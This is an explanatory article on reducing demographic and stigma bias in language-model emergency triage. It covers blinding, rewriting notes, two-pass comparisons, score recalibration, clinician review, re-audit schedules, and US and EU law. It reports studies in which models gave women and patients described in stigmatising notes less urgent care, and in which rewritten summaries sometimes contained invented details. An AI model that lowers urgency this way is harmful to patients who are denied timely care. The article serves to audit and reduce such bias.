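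Which steps a model reasons through may matter more than how much it reasons. Benning and colleagues compared models' ratings with nurses' on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a structured prompt that took the model through triage in stages reached the top of that range. The ESI's own questions are stages of this kind. A model can answer "no" to one and move on, whereas a general request to consider risk factors has no set stopping point. But agreement with nurses doesn't show that the prompt made the ratings fairer.

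More reasoning also partly protects models against stigmatising language, which led all nine models tested by Huang and colleagues to recommend less care. The researchers took the most biased model for each of the four illnesses and raised its reasoning setting to high or maximum. This reduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen-3.5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Llama 4, but didn't remove it. The benefit shrank as the notes became more hostile, and it almost disappeared for Gemini on liver disease in the most hostile notes. Less biased models might respond differently.

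### Rewriting the case first

Huang and colleagues also tried self-correction. They gave each model definitions of stigmatising language, asked it to rewrite the note in neutral words without losing any clinical facts, and then asked for a treatment decision based on the rewritten note. This worked less well than extra reasoning. The models seem to have trouble finding the wording that influences them.

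Rewriting worked better on patients' own accounts. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, made 26% more errors with the patients' voices. One patient with a form of dementia denied having visual hallucinations by saying "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", but most of the models chose a type of dementia known for them.

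The researchers tested several remedies on the 11 models that could carry them all out.

| Remedy | Accuracy gap between clinician's and patients' voices |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points |
| Instruction to ignore how the patient speaks | 8.5 points |
| The same instruction plus step-by-step reasoning | 7.7 points |
| Rewriting the account as a clinical summary first | 4.7 points |

The instruction narrowed the gap between the clinician's version and the patients' versions only by making answers to the clinician's version worse. Rewriting the patients' versions as summaries raised accuracy on them by 3.9 points. It fixed 57% of the errors that appeared only when the question was in a patient's voice, but it made 20% of the previously correct answers wrong, and the summaries sometimes contained invented details. A nurse should therefore be able to see the patient's original words next to the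 summary.

The two results are compatible. Rewriting a patient's story in clinical language can remove a misleading metaphor, but a sentence such as "patient insists that his pain is a 10" is already in clinical language, so the rewriting can leave in place the doubt implied by "insists."

### Blinding

Blinding means removing demographic details before the model reads the case. Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and sex, and changed "he" and "she" to "they". DeepSeek's bias against women necessarily fell to zero, because blinding made the male and female versions of the record identical. This isn't evidence that the advice is right for either patient.

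Blinding also made the ratings less accurate when measured against the nurses' ratings. The share of exact matches fell by 0.9 percentage points for Gemini, about 2 for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, 4.9 for DeepSeek and 8.5 for Nemotron. Losing the patient's age probably explains part of this. The loss of accuracy could be larger in practice, because the study left out obstetric cases. A blinded record of sudden lower abdominal pain could belong to a 70-year-old man or to a 28-year-old woman with an ectopic pregnancy.

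*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* suggests that masking sex and race is reasonable in triage, though not in every clinical task. That seems right for race in most cases, but ectopic pregnancy is a clear counterexample for sex. A hospital could instead remove names, race and insurance status but keep age, sex and pregnancy status.

Even a thoroughly blinded record can reveal the patient's group. A list of medicines may include a contraceptive pill, and a chatbot user may mention that her period is late. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 kinds of indirect detail, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Models tended to change the severity they assigned to a patient when certain words appeared, whether the version was favourable or unfavourable.

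A counterfactual audit can't find this kind of leak, because the medicines and other clues stay the same in both versions of a case. To find it, a hospital would have to compare the blinded ratings of real men and women with what later happened to them.

### Comparing two answers

Instead of hiding a detail, a hospital could check whether it matters in each case:

1. The model rates the full record.
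2. In a fresh conversation, it rates the same record with one detail removed or swapped.
3. If the ratings match, the nurse sees the rating as usual.
4. If they differ, a clinician sees both ratings and the detail that caused the difference, and decides.

This two-pass design preserves legitimate differences in advice. For a possible ectopic pregnancy, the two passes would give different results, and the clinician would see at once that the patient's sex is relevant.

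The extra work for clinicians depends on the model. If they reviewed every case in which swapping the patient's sex changed the rating, the flip rates suggest they would see about 12 in every 100 patients with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 44 with Nemotron. Many of those changes would be noise. But when DeepSeek's ratings for chest pain differed, the woman nearly always got the less urgent one, so those reviews could be well worth the time. Swapping a detail is probably better than removing it, since adding any line to a record can change a model's rating.

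There seems to be no published test of this design. Young and Matthews describe a simpler version, which rates both records and takes the most common answer, but they report no results for it. If the two ratings differ, neither is more common, so the method needs a rule for ties, such as choosing the more urgent level. A consumer chatbot, which has no clinician to consult, could use that rule or ask the user another question. Choosing the more urgent level would reduce under-triage but increase over-triage.

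The design would miss any error that affects both answers. If the note says that the patient "insists" she is in pain, for example, both ratings may be too low.

### Recalibrating scores by group

If a model produces a risk score, a hospital can correct the score without touching the model. Suppose that among women with a score of 10%, 14% turn out to have the disease. The correction multiplies every woman's odds by the same factor:

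(0.14/0.86) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 1.47

A woman with a score of 7% would then have a corrected risk of 9.9%, just under a 10% threshold. A common method called Platt scaling is similar but also fits a second number for each group, which stretches or compresses the scores.

The estimate of 14% is reliable only if it comes from enough patients. With 100 women at that score, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 21%, which includes the original 10%, so the original score might not need correcting. With 1,000 women, the interval is about 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, a hospital would need 100,000 patients with that score to find 1,000 from the group. Hospitals could pool their records, but the right correction may differ between hospitals.

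The choice of outcome to check the score against matters even more. If doctors diagnose only 10 of those 14 cases, the score looks accurate and the hospital doesn't correct it. In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek's triage levels already matched hospital admissions about equally well for both sexes, so recalibrating against admissions would have barely reduced its bias against women.

Recalibrating a language model's triage scores by demographic group also seems to be untested. Many products give only a triage level or a paragraph of advice, so there is no risk score to correct.

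### Protocols and clinician review

A structured protocol can limit bias by making the software collect the same facts from everyone. A chatbot that must ask every person with chest pain the same questions can't ask only women about stress. The protocol doesn't guarantee that the model will weigh everyone's answers equally, and someone still has to decide which questions it includes.

Hospitals often rely on clinicians as the final safeguard, but no study seems to have directly tested whether they catch demographically biased triage advice from a language model. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. Huang and colleagues cite research in which physicians who read stigmatising notes also chose less aggressive treatment, so the same sentence could mislead both the model and its reviewer. Most of the physicians in Google's tests also missed the false claim about skin thickness.

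Reviewers must also check patients whose urgency the model may have underestimated. Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every rating at level 1 or 2. This would catch some over-triage, but no one would check the rating of a woman whose heart attack the model put at level 3. Also reviewing level 3 ratings for dangerous complaints, such as chest pain, would be safer.

A hospital could test its own reviewers fairly easily. It could give nurses simulated cases in which some of the model's suggestions are deliberately too low, half of them for men and half for women, and count how many the nurses override. Nurses might also catch more errors if they chose a level themselves and recorded it before seeing the model's. Young and Matthews propose that hospitals store each suggestion with the nurse's final decision, which would show whether nurses override the model more often for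 one group.

### When to test again

An audit's findings apply to the system as tested, including its settings. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews ran some models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain about 0.4 points higher on a 10-point scale, yet offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often. Qwen3.6 35B rated pain about 0.4 points lower with reasoning on. In 46 of 3,120 responses, DeepSeek reached its output limit while still reasoning and gave no usable answer.

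Serving software, the program that runs the model and delivers its answers, may also affect the advice. It was one of several differences between the two copies of Gemma 3 12B that recommended high doses at such different rates. The differences between patients mostly stayed small in these comparisons, but finding that out required repeating the audit.

No official timetable for re-testing seems to exist. A reasonable one would follow changes to the system:

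| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or further training | The full audit, including the noise floor |
| Reasoning switched on or off, or a new effort setting | The full audit, plus a count of missing answers |
| New serving software, provider or precision | The full audit, plus a comparison of average urgency with the old system |
| New instructions, guideline text or blinding | The full audit, plus a check that urgent cases still get urgent ratings |
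| No known change | A fixed set of cases every month and the full audit every year |

The monthly check matters because companies can update a hosted model without notice. Suppose a hospital sends the same 200 cases each month and the noise floor is 2%, so about four answers should differ from the month before even if the model hasn't changed. If 30 differ, the provider has probably changed something, and the hospital should repeat the full audit.

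### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is the main US law against discrimination in healthcare. It prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health programme that receives federal financial assistance (Federal Register notice, 2026). That includes nearly every US hospital, because hospitals take payments from Medicare and Medicaid.

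Section 92.210 of the detailed rule (Federal Register, 2024) bars covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A model that reads whole medical records would normally receive such inputs. The rule doesn't prescribe a particular audit or set an acceptable flip rate.

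A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025. In a June 2026 notice, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) described the ruling as one about gender-identity provisions and said that the other provisions remain in force. The rule's duties on decision tools therefore still appear to apply to race, age, disability and the other listed grounds. The list does not include income, housing or a record of frequent visits, although some of these details changed models' ratings more than race did.

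Another change could matter more for AI. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 final rule under which HHS no longer uses disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact is unequal harm from a practice that is neutral on its face. Bias in a language model is usually of this kind, since nobody intends it. Section 1557 builds on Title VI, so the change may weaken claims about racial bias in triage tools, but its effect on the section 1557 rule is unclear.

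### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. The provider of such a system must examine its data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and take measures to correct them. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after sale. A hospital that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and monitor its performance. Under strict conditions, the Act lets providers detect and correct bias using sensitive data such as ethnicity, which they would need for many of the checks above.

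Under the Act, these high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage, so a hospital should check the current timetable before assuming they already apply.

### Are consumer chatbots covered?

Whether section 1557 covers a health chatbot depends mainly on who offers it and whether federal money supports the programme. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website to advise patients is covered. A company that offers one directly to the public, as OpenAI does with Health in ChatGPT, probably isn't if its health service receives no federal financial assistance. The same model could give the same biased advice about chest pain in both places, but only the hospital would have a duty under section 1557 to look for the bias.

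Under the EU AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states. A general chatbot doesn't become a high-risk triage system just because someone asks it about chest pain, though its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. A product marketed for judging how urgently people need care is more likely to count as high-risk, either as a triage system or as a medical device that needs independent assessment.
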